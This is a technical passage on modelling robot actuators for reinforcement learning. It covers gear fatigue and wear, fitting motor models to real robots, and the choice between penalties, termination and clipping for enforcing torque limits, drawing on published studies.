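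Torque in a walking robot varies irregularly, so an algorithm called rainflow counting first sorts it into cycles. Suppose a joint's torque goes from 0 to 50 N·m, dips to 30, rises to 40 and returns to 0. Rainflow counting treats the small swing between 30 and 40 as one cycle with a range of 10, and the overall rise to 50 and return to 0 as another with a range of 50. Counting each rise or fall as half a cycle would split the large cycle and, with b = 6, underestimate the damage by 37%.

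For a gear of fixed shape, torque can replace stress in the calculation. Suppose the teeth in the example knee survive a million cycles with an amplitude of 27 N·m, again with b = 6. A 2 Hz gait that loads the knee from 0 to 54 N·m and back makes 7,200 such cycles an hour, so the teeth last 139 hours. A policy that reverses the torque at every step of a 50 Hz controller makes 25 full cycles a second, or 90,000 an hour. If the torque alternates between +10 and −10 N·m, the teeth last about 4,300 hours, because the smaller amplitude lengthens their life more than the extra cycles shorten it.

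Backlash changes that result. With the half-degree gap described earlier, the teeth collide at 4.6 rad/s after each reversal. If the gears have a stiffness of 2,000 N·m/rad and no damping, the torque on the teeth peaks at about 30 N·m, three times what the motor produces. At that amplitude the teeth last less than 6 hours. Damping would lower the peak, but an engineer who counts cycles from the commanded torque can still miss most of the damage.

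### The cube law for gear life

Gears and bearings also go through load cycles when the torque is steady, because each tooth or ball takes the load again as the parts turn. Gear makers therefore base life on speed as well as torque. Harmonic Drive (2014), a maker of strain-wave gears, gives this formula in its catalogue:

L₅₀ = L_n (n_N / n_av) (T_N / T_av)³

L₅₀ is the number of operating hours after which about half the gears should have failed. The rated speed and torque are n_N and T_N, and the average speed and torque in use are n_av and T_av. L_n is 35,000 hours for most of the listed series and 50,000 hours for the longest-lived.

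Life is inversely proportional to the cube of the average torque, so a 25% higher average load divides it by 1.25³ = 1.95, roughly halving it. The average must also be a cubic mean, which is the cube root of the average cubed torque. A gait that needs 54 N·m for a quarter of the joint's travel and nothing for the rest has a plain average of 13.5 N·m, but it damages the bearing as much as a steady 34 N·m. Using the plain average would overestimate the life by a factor of 16.

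Harmonic Drive sets separate limits for repeated peak torques and for momentary ones, such as those in emergency stops. In its worked example, a gear can take a momentary torque of 500 N·m, lasting 0.15 seconds, 1,190 times. If a leg's gear took that torque at every step of a 2 Hz gait, it would reach this limit in about ten minutes.

The life formula covers only the wave generator's bearing, because Harmonic Drive rates the flexible cup for infinite fatigue life. But Guida and colleagues list fatigue fracture of the cup as the most common failure. Both can be right if cups break mainly because of manufacturing defects, poor assembly or loads above the rating. Even so, the formula is not reliable for a policy that regularly exceeds the rated peaks.

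### Surface wear

Sliding surfaces lose material even when nothing cracks. Archard's law gives the volume lost:

V = K F s / H

F is the force pressing the surfaces together, s the sliding distance, H the hardness of the softer material and K a wear coefficient found by experiment. Wear is proportional to force, so 25% more load removes 25% more material over the same distance. Under the cube law for bearings, the same increase in load does 95% more damage.

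Archard's law treats K as constant, but K rises when the grease ages or fills with metal particles. To calculate backlash from the lost volume, a simulator also needs the location of the wear on the teeth. Guida and colleagues found that the cup's teeth wear most near the input side, because the wave generator bends the cup into a slight cone.

### A gear that broke on the second flip

Kang and colleagues trained their one-legged robot's front-flip policy with a penalty on contact impulses, which are force multiplied by time. In testing, the robot landed its first flip, but the sun gear, the central gear of an ankle gearbox, fractured on the second landing. Two motors drive the ankle through a closed linkage, which can pass much of an impact to one gear even if the total impulse is small.

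The team therefore estimated the load on the transmission itself. At each physics step, the simulator converts the contact impulses λ into joint torques:

τ_inst = Σ Jᵀλ / Δt

It then averages the absolute values over one control interval to get τ_load. A relaxed log barrier turns this load x into a reward term:

b(x) = f(x + 30) + f(30 − x)

f(z) = log z for z ≥ 1, and −½((z − 2)² − 1) for z < 1

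An ordinary logarithm is undefined beyond the limit, so the second formula uses a steep parabola there. Before weighting, the term falls gradually from 6.8 at zero load to 4.1 at a load of 29, then drops sharply to −20 at 35 and −67 at 40.

An impact is so brief that a policy may still learn movements that cause an occasional overload but bring later reward. Kang and colleagues therefore also ended the episode with 50% probability whenever the load exceeded a critical threshold. Ending episodes at random, rather than every time, left the policy some room to explore early in training.

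The first policy landed flat-footed, and slight differences in the foot's angle made it skid or twist unpredictably. The new policy touched down on one corner of the foot and rolled onto the rest, which spread the impact over a longer time. In simulation, the average load stayed about the same, but the peaks were lower and varied less. On the real robot, the estimated peak torque on the motor side of the gears fell from about 21 to 17 N·m, and the robot completed eight flips without a mechanical failure.

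Eight flips without a broken gear are weak evidence of durability, because a gear with a 31% chance of breaking on each flip would still survive all eight about one time in twenty. The comparison also includes only one broken gear, which may have been weaker than average.

Whether the new landing solved the problem also depends on how the gear failed. If the gear breaks only above some load between 17 and 21 N·m, the new landing may have solved it. If the first landing started a crack and the second finished it, the lower load may only have delayed the failure. With b = 6, a drop from 21 to 17 N·m lengthens fatigue life by a factor of 3.6, from two flips to about seven. Stress-life curves are unreliable for so few cycles, but the estimate is close enough to eight that the test can't rule out fatigue. Running a few hundred more landings, or inspecting the gear under a microscope after the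 eighth, would provide much better evidence.

### Broken hardware in other projects

Researchers mostly mention wear in passing. Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained ROBOTIS-OP3 humanoids to play one-against-one soccer in a simulator with ideal actuators. Energetic gaits and kicks broke the real robots' knee gears. After the team penalised the time integral of torque peaks above 5 N·m, the gears rarely broke. But the hip joints still came loose and the joint encoders lost calibration, so performance fell quickly without regular maintenance. The team also modified the hips to spread the load and reduce fatigue breakages.

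Robot hands wear too, since they make contact constantly. *ROBEL* (2019), which describes a set of low-cost robots for learning experiments, reports 19 broken motors in 9,000 training hours at one site and 10 in 5,000 hours at another. Both rates are about one every 500 hours and include the period when the robots were still under development. In *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (2026), the fingers of a LEAP Hand gradually loosened with repeated use.

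Some failures have causes other than the gears or the policy. *DeXtreme* (2022) describes most of its trials as using a hand with a "worn-out thumb", but the fault was a loose wire, and the policy still worked surprisingly well. Better hardware also helps. Earlier versions of the hand in *All the Feels* (2022) had three motor failures and a broken printed part, while a later one ran for over 400 hours without a breakage. The robot in *Berkeley Humanoid* (2024) fell 38 times, and the only damage came from loose screws and glue. None of these projects ran a conventional controller for the same number of hours, so they don't show that learned policies do more damage to hardware.

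### Training for a longer life

A few researchers have included remaining life directly in training. In *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Health Aware Control Strategy*, Jha, Weber and colleagues (2020) simulated a DC motor with a shaft that wears and rewarded the controller for keeping the predicted remaining life near a desired value.

Wu, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Prolonging Tool Life*, went further and broke real parts. A robot arm used 3D-printed tools to push a 2 kg object or open a door. After each simulated episode, the software did the following:

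1. It calculated the stress history at every point of the tool by finite element analysis, which divides a solid into many small pieces.
2. It applied rainflow counting, Basquin's law and Miner's rule to find the damage D at each point.
3. It computed how many more such episodes the most damaged point could survive, 1/D − 1.
4. It rewarded longer life, but only if the robot had completed the task, and spread this reward back over the earlier steps of the episode.

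This avoids the short-episode problem much as the final-temperature method does for motor heat. The tool doesn't have to come near failure in training, because the calculation assumes every later episode will do the same damage.

The reward was hard to scale because nobody knew in advance how long a tool could last. A fixed reward of 1 − 1/life barely distinguishes a tool that lasts 1,000 episodes from one that lasts 8,000. Wu and colleagues instead scaled each result against the range of results from up to 500 recent successful episodes, and tool life improved much more during training than with the fixed reward.

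In simulated pushing, the tools lasted 1.3 to 8 times as long as they did with a policy trained only on the task. The team then repeated the tasks on the real arm until the tools broke or a preset limit was reached, with three trials in each case.

| Task and tool | Uses with task-only policy | Uses with life-aware policy |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing, tool 1 | 844 | 1,682 |
| Pushing, tool 2 | 281 | Over 900 |
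| Door, tool 1 | 611 | Over 1,900 |
| Door, tool 2 | 522 | 824 |

This is much stronger evidence of durability than eight flips. The tools had small notches to make them fail sooner, so the ratios matter more than the absolute lifetimes. A policy that minimised torque did worse in simulation, because it sometimes pushed with a weak part of the tool, where even a small force caused high stress.

This method would be harder to apply to a gearbox. The arm used each tool for a short, repeatable task, whereas a walking robot loads its gears differently on every surface. Wu and colleagues also note that the method needs simulated stresses, so the policy can't respond to the tool's actual condition during use.

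### Why wear is the hardest state to model

Wear is much slower than heating. Guida and colleagues put the average time between failures of industrial robots in the tens of thousands of hours, which leaves too few failures to fit a good model. Gears of the same type also vary widely in how long they last. According to Harmonic Drive, a tenth of its gears fail by about one-fifth of L₅₀, the time by which half have failed. In the company's example, L₅₀ is 38,000 hours, so a tenth would fail within about 7,600 hours.

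Few robots measure wear directly. A joint controller responds to extra friction by increasing the motor current, so the joint may still follow its commands while the gear deteriorates. Guida and colleagues suggest looking for changes in vibration and for differences between commanded and measured positions.

Wear also changes the machine that the policy learned to control, and it can make further wear faster. If the backlash in the example knee doubles to one degree, the jitter described above makes the teeth collide at 6.6 rad/s instead of 4.6. The peak torque on the teeth rises from about 30 to 37 N·m, which more than triples the fatigue damage per cycle.

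A policy can learn to cope with some wear. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) gives each joint a health value between 0 and 1 and multiplies the commanded torque by it. The robot can't observe these values directly when deployed. Scaling the torque models a weakened joint, but not backlash or static friction. The simulator also imposes the damage regardless of what the policy does, so the policy can't learn to prevent it.

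### Simpler penalties

An engineer without a full wear model can penalise the loads that cause most of the damage. The catalogue formula for strain-wave gears implies that the rate of bearing damage is proportional to |ω||τ|³. A simulator can add up this quantity at every step and use it as a penalty, even in a short episode. For overloads, *SafeFall* (2025), which trains humanoids to fall with less damage, takes a load threshold for each joint from the hardware specifications.

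| Penalty | What it reduces | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Contact impulse | Hard landings | Impacts that a linkage concentrates on one gear |
| Gear load estimated from contacts | Gear overloads on landing | Loads from the motor itself |
| Torque above a threshold | Breakage from high peaks | Frequent loads just below the threshold |
| Torque reversals | Rattling across the backlash | Heavy loads in one direction |
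| Speed times torque cubed | Bearing fatigue | Single overloads, and damage at standstill |

The torques in these penalties should include those from impacts as well as from the motor. In a simulator with rigid gears and no backlash, a reversal puts no extra load on the teeth, so the reversal penalty has to account for collisions that the simulator doesn't compute. Its weight must therefore come from tests on real gears or from a separate model of one joint that includes backlash.

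## Fitting the actuator model to the real machine

An engineer can set an actuator model's parameters by copying them from the manufacturer's data sheet, measuring one motor on a bench, or fitting a few physical constants to recordings of the whole robot. Another option is to train a neural network to imitate the actuator. The engineer can also leave the simulator unchanged and reprogram the real drive to behave like the simulated one.

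| Method | Data and sensors needed | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sheet | None | Covers the limits | No friction or delay of the assembled joint |
| Bench test | One motor and a known load, plus a torque sensor for the limits | Isolates the motor | Misses errors in the rest of the robot |
| Physical fit | Seconds to minutes of joint angles and commands | Few numbers, each with a physical meaning | Finds only effects that the equation contains |
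| Neural model | Minutes to hours of data, sometimes with torque sensors | Captures friction and lag without a formula | Unreliable outside its data |
| Reprogrammed drive | Motor constants and access to the drive's current command | One policy can suit different hardware | Cannot exceed the motor's limits |

### Data sheets and bench tests

A data sheet is free to use and covers the region near the limits, where measuring is riskiest. But some entries are product ratings, not physical limits. For example, Boston Dynamics' *Spot Specifications* lists a top speed of 1.6 m/s for Spot, the company's four-legged robot, although Spot has run at 5.2 m/s with a learned policy.

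Measuring the envelope takes a dynamometer, a machine that loads the motor's shaft and measures its torque. Measuring friction and inertia takes less equipment. In *Achieving Precise and Reliable Locomotion with Differentiable Simulation-Based System Identification*, Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues (2025) clamped a motor from a two-legged robot to a table and attached a rod of known mass and inertia. They recorded the motor's angle and speed as it followed random, smooth motions. They set the PD controller to half its usual stiffness or less, because a stiff controller hides the motor's own behaviour.

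They then fitted damping, friction and rotor inertia in MuJoCo. On recordings not used for the fit, the fitted model's mean squared error was about an eighth that of a model without friction or damping. In seven seconds on the real robot, a policy trained with the fitted values walked 1.64 metres and turned 27° off course, while a policy trained without them walked 1.12 metres and turned 109° off course. That baseline was easy to beat because its training included no joint friction, damping or randomisation.

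A good bench result may not carry over to the assembled robot. Bjelonic and colleagues bolted a hip actuator from Tytan, a 52 kg four-legged robot, to a frame. The fitted inertia agreed with their calculations to within 2% for the rotor and 15% with an added weight. On the whole robot, the fitted inertia of one hip joint was 0.106 kg·m², four times what the motor and its firmware could account for. Pendulum tests suggest that much of the difference came from the thigh, which a test of the motor alone would not include. The tests gave a thigh inertia of about 0.079 kg·m², with a wide margin of error, compared with 0.023 kg·m² in the design files.

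The drive firmware's compensation for friction and torque ripple also made the joint appear heavier, so an engineer should take the measurements with the same firmware settings as the finished robot will use.

### PACE: fitting the whole robot

Bjelonic and colleagues call their whole-robot method PACE (Precise Adaptation through Continuous Evolution). It has four steps:

1. The engineer fixes the robot's trunk in the air so that the legs swing freely, with fairly soft PD controllers on the joints.
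2. All the joints follow a chirp, an oscillation of rising frequency, for 20 to 60 seconds. It starts at 0.1 Hz and goes up to 10 Hz if the structure allows. The robot logs the commands and the joint angles.
3. The simulator replays the commands on 4,096 copies of the robot, each with different constants, and computes the mean squared difference between the simulated and real joint angles.
4. An evolutionary search algorithm, CMA-ES, draws new constants near the best ones, and the replay starts again. The search takes 10 to 24 hours on one graphics card.

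Leaving out the firmware's compensation, each simulated joint follows

I q̈ + d q̇ = sat(k_p (q_target − q + b) − k_d q̇) + τ_f

where I is the inertia, d the damping, b an angle offset and τ_f the friction torque. The function "sat" clips the motor torque to its limits. With one delay shared by all the joints, a robot with n joints has 4n + 1 constants to fit.

Joint angles alone cannot fix the scale of these constants, because doubling every torque and the inertia leaves the joint's motion unchanged. Bjelonic and colleagues set the scale by treating the controller's gains as known, but those gains are only as accurate as the motor constant used to convert current to torque. If the real motor produces 10% less torque per ampere than its drive assumes, the fitted inertia and damping come out 11% too high. The simulated joint still moves correctly, but its torques in N·m are wrong, so a torque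 limit from another source can't be applied to them directly.

Constants fitted on Tytan at one controller stiffness also predicted its motion at more than twice that stiffness, which suggests that they describe the joint itself and not just one recording. On ANYmal, a policy trained with only the URDF values failed to walk forward, and a crane had to catch the robot. A policy trained with PACE averaged 0.85 m/s at a commanded 1 m/s, although training did not randomise the robot's dynamics. A policy trained with a neural actuator model walked equally well, but the original version of that model needed about four minutes of torque-sensor data, while PACE needed 20 seconds of joint angles.

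Swinging the legs in the air would hardly have revealed the battery's current limit, which later held the running ANYmal to about 3 m/s.

### Spot: fitting the torque-speed limits

Boston Dynamics released a research version of Spot that gives users direct control of its joints. In *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025) used it to fit the motor limits. They trained a first policy with default actuator values, ran it on the robot and searched for eight constants that would make the simulation match the robot. Two were the friction of the hips and of the knees. The other six were the knees' maximum torque, top speed and corner speed in each direction.

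Replaying commands step by step, as PACE does, works badly for a running robot. Small errors accumulate until the simulated and real runs no longer line up, and Spot's sensors don't measure everything needed to restart the simulation from the robot's true state. Miller and colleagues therefore pooled the joint angles, joint speeds and policy actions from each run and compared the simulated and real distributions using the Wasserstein distance and maximum mean discrepancy. The Wasserstein distance is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. Maximum mean discrepancy compares the averages of the two distributions after mapping the data into a space with more dimensions.

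CMA-ES then adjusted the constants over 100 rounds. In one direction, the fitted knee can produce 97 N·m up to 9.5 rad/s. Above that speed, its torque falls, reaching zero at 25 rad/s. The team retrained the policy with the fitted values and small changes to the reward. Spot's top speed rose from 3.7 to 5.2 m/s, with a gait that lifts all four feet off the ground at once. Earlier attempts at such a gait had failed on the real robot.

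The one remaining mismatch was that the real knees could not produce enough torque while the legs swung back into position, so the swing took longer than in simulation. Miller and colleagues attribute this to limits on power distribution, which their model leaves out. That is plausible, because the fitted values allow each knee about 980 watts. If all four knees peaked together, they would use 3.9 kilowatts and empty Spot's 564 watt-hour battery in less than nine minutes.

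The missing power limit may also have distorted the fit. The limit affected the real robot's runs, but the search could reproduce that effect only by changing friction and the limits of single joints. The fitted torque could therefore be too low when one knee works alone and too high when four work at once.

### Neural actuator models

A neural network can learn friction and lag that no simple formula describes. Hwangbo and colleagues introduced this approach in 2019 with ActuatorNet, which predicts the torque of an ANYmal joint from its recent position and speed errors. Training it requires measured torques, but few robots have torque sensors in their joints.

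Motor current is a poor substitute for measured torque on cheap geared servos. In *NeuralActuator*, Dou, Onyemelukwe and colleagues (2026) fitted a straight line between current and torque for each joint of a small arm. For two joints the line had a negative slope, as if more current produced less torque.

Fey and colleagues trained their Unsupervised Actuator Net (UAN) without torque measurements, for a six-joint arm mounted on a four-legged robot. They recorded each joint's motion for about 50 seconds while driving it with square and sine waves, then recorded all the joints for five minutes under random torques. In simulation, the network receives the last 100 milliseconds of a joint's position and speed errors and adds a corrective torque. Reinforcement learning rewards it for bringing the simulated joint angles closer to the recorded ones.

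The team then tested the UAN on a recorded throw that was not in the training data. Its error was lower than that of ActuatorNet or a model with fitted constants for friction, damping and armature. They also trained a throwing policy with each model. The ActuatorNet and fitted-constant policies looked promising in simulation but did less well on the real arm. The UAN policy threw farthest on the real arm and had the smallest gap between simulated and real distance.

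Fey and colleagues conclude that the UAN reduces reward hacking, in which a policy earns reward by exploiting flaws in the simulator. The throws support this for friction and lag, but the team still had to cap the joints' total power in simulation, because the real arm otherwise tended to trip its power protection. The UAN could not have learned this cap, since it handles each joint separately and total power depends on all of them. The athletic motions also broke two of the arm's links during development, and the team reinforced the arm.

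Dou and colleagues' NeuralActuator uses more sensors. Its inputs include motor current, supply voltage and coil temperature, and it estimates outside forces on the arm as well as joint torque. The team collected about 95 minutes of data with two small arms, one moved by hand and the other copying it. They trained the torque output by making a simulated arm follow the recorded path, so they needed no torque sensor.

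On held-out recordings, the simulated joint angles were off by about 3° on average over 10 seconds. The team also trained the model on an industrial arm that does have torque sensors, where its torque error averaged 0.5 to 1.0 N·m, with true torques of up to 30 N·m. Errors build up in longer simulations.

Such a network could in principle reproduce the effects of battery voltage sag or a hot winding if its inputs included voltage and temperature. The training data would have to include both conditions, and the simulator would need battery and thermal models to supply those inputs.

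### Reprogramming the drive

*Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (Yamamori, Ishihara and colleagues, 2026) trains the policy with an ideal joint that follows a PD law exactly, then makes the real joint copy it. A controller on each joint first computes the command that would produce the ideal motion. Feedback corrects the remaining error, and a disturbance observer estimates friction and outside loads from the commanded torque and measured speed so the controller can cancel them. The design needs only basic motor constants and no recordings of the task.

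On a servo with a 99:1 gear, the average deviation from the simulated angle fell from 0.049 rad with the factory controller to 0.0026 rad, without the disturbance observer. In a reaching task with a seven-joint arm, the hand's deviation fell from 37 mm to 2.6 mm. A hand-tuned PD controller achieved 4.7 mm and followed the simulated speed more closely. Much of the gain therefore came from replacing the factory controller.

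Yamamori and colleagues state that the method works only while the motor can follow the ideal motion within its bandwidth and saturation limits. Cancelling friction also uses some of the available torque. At 24 rad/s, the example knee can produce 21.6 N·m, so overcoming 2 N·m of friction would leave 19.6 N·m for the motion. The simulator still needs a torque-speed envelope, lowered by the torque the drive uses for compensation.

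### Where the data stop

Recordings of gentle motion stay far from the motor's limits. Suppose the example knee swings the lower leg by 0.3 rad to either side at 2 Hz, the highest frequency that Bjelonic and colleagues could use on the suspended ANYmal. If we ignore gravity and friction, the joint peaks at 3.8 rad/s and 13 N·m, and the motor uses at most 7.4 of its 48 volts. A drive with a 12-volt supply and a 10-ampere limit would produce the same recording.

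Faster oscillations reach the torque limit but not the speed limit. At 10 Hz, a swing of 0.05 rad takes roughly the full 54 N·m, yet the joint never exceeds about 3 rad/s. Accelerating the leg to 24 rad/s at full effort and stopping it takes about 180° of travel, more than most knees have. An engineer needs a dynamometer or a robot that is running to record the sloping part of the envelope.

A physical formula at least extrapolates predictably beyond the data. The damping that PACE found on ANYmal is about 5 N·m per rad/s. At the joint's top speed of 8.5 rad/s, that would use up nearly half of its 89 N·m of torque. The simulated robot is too weak if the real drag levels off before then, and too strong if the drag rises faster.

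A neural network has no such built-in shape. Kovalev and colleagues first tried one for their motor but abandoned it because its predictions varied widely where data were sparse. Collecting more varied data would have risked damaging the motor.

An optimiser makes the problem worse because it favours motions for which the model overestimates what the motor can do, and many of these are outside the range of the recordings. A small average error on recordings of gentle motions is therefore weak evidence that the model will be accurate for the motions the policy chooses.

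### Refitting at the limits

The remedy is to let the policy show where the data are missing:

1. Put the data-sheet limits into the model before fitting anything, so that the first policy has a rough boundary.
2. Train a policy and run it on the real robot with a tether, raising the speed in steps.
3. Record joint angle, joint speed, commanded torque, motor current, bus voltage and temperature, especially when the motor falls short of the command.
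4. Refit the model. If no values reproduce those moments, the model lacks a term, and randomising its existing constants won't supply it.
5. Retrain and repeat until the model predicts the new policy's recordings before any refitting.

Miller and colleagues needed only one pass, probably because their first recordings already included commands to run at 4 m/s, faster than the first policy could sustain. ASAP, a method described in the thesis *Learning Humanoid Control from Simulation to Real to Simulation*, uses a similar loop for humanoids. It uses recordings of the real robot to learn a correction to the policy's actions, adds that correction to the simulator and continues training the policy there.

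The loop corrects overestimates of the motor's capability more reliably than underestimates. If the model overestimates the motor, the next policy commands more torque than the motor can produce, and the shortfall appears in the recording. An underestimate goes undetected because the policy stays within the false limit, so the recordings never show that the motor can exceed it. An occasional run with slightly loosened limits can uncover such an error.

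The choice of held-out data matters as much as the size of the error. Dou and colleagues held out a tenth of their recordings, but these mostly contain the same kinds of motion as the training data, so they test the model within the range it was fitted to. Changing the controller's stiffness, as Bjelonic and colleagues did, or holding out a whole type of motion, as Fey and colleagues did with the throw, is a harder test. If the fit used only joint angles, measurements from a torque sensor provide a further check.

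The model also has to work inside a complete robot. Kovalev and colleagues ran one policy ten times each on the real robot, in a simulation with the fitted motor, and in a simulation without the fit. Over seven seconds, the simulated robot's displacement differed from the real one's by 0.16 metres with the fit and 1.13 metres without it. The simulated robot also fell over without the fit.

The most useful test for a missing limit is to hold back the fastest runs from the fit. An engineer can fit the model to runs of up to 3 m/s and predict the torques and joint speeds at 4 m/s, then add the fast runs and fit again. If the prediction fails or the constants shift noticeably, the model is probably missing a term.

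## Choosing between a penalty and a hard constraint

An accurately fitted torque limit does little good if breaking it still pays. Suppose each newton-metre beyond the example knee's 54 N·m earns the policy 0.02 of reward per step, because the robot runs faster. The engineer subtracts 0.001 times the square of the excess. If the simulator delivers whatever torque the policy commands, an excess of e N·m changes the reward by

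0.02e − 0.001e²

This is largest at e = 10, so the best policy uses 64 N·m, and longer training only brings the policy closer to that torque. A weight ten times larger reduces the excess to 1 N·m. No weight removes the excess entirely, because a squared penalty is almost flat just above the limit.

A linear penalty, k × e, has the same slope everywhere. If k is above 0.02, any excess lowers the total reward and the best policy stays at 54 N·m, but if k is below 0.02, any excess raises it and the torque increases until something else limits it. Engineers rarely know this threshold, and it changes with the task. If extra torque is worth 0.03 per N·m in a sprint, a linear penalty with a slope of 0.025 no longer limits the torque, while the squared penalty lets the excess grow from 10 to 15 N·m.

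### Other places for the limit

Both of these are reward penalties. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) describes the general form, a main reward R₀ combined with weighted penalty terms:

R = λ₀R₀ − Σ λᵢRᵢ

A barrier lowers the reward before the torque reaches the limit. The classic version adds the term w log(τ_lim − τ) to the reward, and this term falls towards minus infinity as the torque τ approaches τ_lim. With w = 0.01, the best policy in the example stops 0.5 N·m short of the limit, and with w = 0.1 it stops 5 N·m short. The logarithm is undefined beyond the limit, so if an untrained policy starts there, the barrier needs a modified formula, such as the relaxed barrier that Kang and colleagues used for gear loads.

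A constrained Markov decision process keeps the limit separate from the reward. Each step has a cost, such as the excess torque. The learning algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected reward J_R whose expected total cost J_C stays within a budget d. One common method uses a Lagrange multiplier λ:

maximise J_R − λ(J_C − d),  λ ← max(0, λ + β(J_C − d))

After each round of training, the second formula raises λ if the policy went over budget and lowers it if the policy stayed under. The constant β sets how fast λ changes. In the example, with a budget of zero, λ is the slope of a linear penalty. It climbs from zero until it passes 0.02 and the excess disappears, so nobody has to know the critical value in advance. (The update printed in *ECO*, the study of energy use in a small humanoid, has a minus sign before β. That would lower the multiplier when the robot uses too much energy,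 contrary to the paper's own description.)

Termination takes away future reward. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT* (Constraints as Terminations), give each step a termination probability

δ = max over all limits of p × min(1, e/e_max)

where e is the excess over a limit, e_max is a running average of the largest recent excess, and p is the highest probability allowed for that limit. The simulated robot doesn't have to stop. The algorithm multiplies the reward from that step onward by 1 − δ.

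Termination works like a linear penalty whose weight depends on the robot's expected future reward. If that reward is 100 units, p is 0.25 and e_max is 10 N·m, each newton-metre of excess reduces it by 2.5 units, 125 times the reward gained from the extra torque. This loss grows as training reduces e_max. But a robot whose expected future reward is below 0.8 units, perhaps because it is already falling, still gains by exceeding the limit.

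Clipping puts the limit inside the simulator:

τ = min(max(τ_command, τ_lower), τ_upper)

If the simulator clips torque at the motor's limit, the policy gains nothing by commanding more, because the excess never reaches the joint. Only clipping is a hard constraint in the strict sense that no command can break it. Other methods, such as penalties, influence what the policy learns, but a trained policy may still exceed the limit.

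### Brief violations within an average budget

*Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) uses two kinds of constraint. An average constraint limits the mean of a physical quantity, such as the speed of a foot while it touches the ground. A probabilistic constraint limits how often an undesirable event happens. For joint torque, the average fraction of the 12 joints outside their limits must stay below 0.025.

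Because the constraint averages violations over all twelve joints, one joint could exceed its torque limit 30% of the time if the other eleven never did. A torque 1 N·m over the limit also counts the same as one 100 N·m over.

Averaging the excess torque accounts for the size of each violation but still permits rare peaks. In a 20-second episode with 1,000 steps, a mean excess of 0.1 N·m allows one step to exceed the limit by 100 N·m. The mean also runs over thousands of simulated robots, so a few can break the limit badly if the rest keep the mean low.

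A budget on the total suits energy use, because the total determines how long the battery lasts. A gear can break on one landing, so its load limit needs a check at every step instead.

### The case for each approach

A penalty can start well below the limit. If the simulator clips torque at 54 N·m but the real motor can produce only 49, the policy may learn motions that need up to 5 N·m more than the motor can deliver. A penalty that starts at 45 N·m makes the policy more likely to keep a margin. Penalties also work when the exact limit is unknown, as with gear wear, where less load is better at any level.

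Slow states such as motor temperature are another reason to use penalties, because an episode usually ends before a motor overheats.

A hard constraint is meant to stop a policy from exceeding the motor's torque limit to gain speed, which a penalty allows if the speed earns enough reward. Constraint limits also have physical units, so an engineer can take them from a data sheet instead of guessing a weight. The engineer still has to tune the maximum probability for termination and the steepness for barriers, and a budget that is too small can make the task impossible.

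*Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) points out that a simulator can enforce a maximum torque directly but not a maximum ground reaction force. The force on a foot results from the impact, and capping it would let the foot sink into the floor. The method uses termination for limits that the simulator cannot enforce directly.

### What clipping leaves unsolved

Clipping torque at 54 N·m makes commands of 60 and 90 N·m produce the same torque and earn the same reward. Training therefore does not favor the smaller command, and commands can stay far beyond the limit.

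With a PD gain of 60 N·m/rad, and ignoring damping, the knee reaches its torque limit of 54 N·m when its target is 0.9 rad away. If the policy sets the target 2 rad away, the knee has to move 1.1 rad toward it before the torque starts to fall. Until then, the knee pushes at full torque and can't yield to an unexpected contact as a spring would.

A small penalty on the difference between the commanded and the clipped torque solves most of this problem. When the simulator clips the torque, commanding an excess of e adds almost nothing to the task reward, so the total reward changes by roughly −0.001e², which is largest at e = 0. The same squared penalty allowed 10 N·m of excess without clipping, but it is enough when combined with clipping.

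Clipping also relies entirely on the motor model, so the policy trains with any error in the modelled limit. Varying the limit within its measured uncertainty during training makes the policy less dependent on one exact value.

### Constraints in place of reward terms

Kim and colleagues used three reward terms and 11 constraints to train walking policies for six four-legged robots and one humanoid, weighing from 11 to 135 kg. Comparable earlier work used 6 to 14 reward terms. Between robots, they changed only one reward weight and the constraint settings that depend on a robot's size and shape.

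They also compared the tuning effort on a simulated robot that bumped its body, slipped and used the wrong gait. They needed nine rounds of tuning with penalties alone, and three with constraints, one for each problem. One penalty setting stopped the slipping but cut the speed reward from 0.96 to 0.78. The comparison is more a demonstration than a measurement, because they chose the starting weights and often changed them by a factor of 100 at a time.

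Their algorithm puts a logarithmic barrier on each constraint's expected cost. When the policy exceeds a limit, the algorithm temporarily raises that limit to just above the current cost, which keeps the logarithm defined. A barrier that was steep near the limit let the policy violate some constraints, while a gentler one kept costs far below their limits and lowered the task reward. During 25 minutes of outdoor walking by their robot Raibo, the average torque cost was 0.002, well below the limit of 0.025.

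But the torque and speed limits came from the robots' description files, so these constraints enforce a box limit. The fix is simple. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) writes the torque constraint as

c = τ − τ_lim

and counts a violation when c is positive. Replacing the fixed τ_lim with the motor's upper bound at the present speed turns this into a torque-speed constraint. The lower bound needs a matching constraint for torque in the other direction.

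### Termination on a real robot

Chane-Sane and colleagues tested termination on Solo-12, a light four-legged robot whose motors should not exceed 3 N·m of torque. On flat ground in simulation, the policy trained with termination exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time and earned a reward of 683. The policy trained with their version of P3O, which penalises a policy only while it is violating a constraint, exceeded the limit 8% of the time and earned 593.

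When any violation ended all future reward, the policy learned nothing, probably because an untrained robot always breaks some limit. The successful version set the maximum termination probability to 1 only for collisions and hard foot impacts. For torque, the maximum rose from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. *OmniXtreme* also loosened its episode-termination thresholds by half when training its corrective policy, so that the policy could learn to recover from large errors.

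On the real robot, Chane-Sane and colleagues compared two ways of specifying the task, with 160 attempts each on stairs, a slope and a platform. When following the commanded speed earned a reward, the robot succeeded 79% of the time and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. When following the speed was a constraint instead, success rose to 91% and torque violations rose to 1.7%. Most of the difference came from climbing stairs sideways, which the robot often would not attempt when trained with the reward.

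So even with termination, a policy still has to trade off performing the task against staying within the motor limit. That trade-off now depends on the termination probabilities, and the policy may avoid a difficult task to stay within its limits.

### Energy limits and smoothness limits

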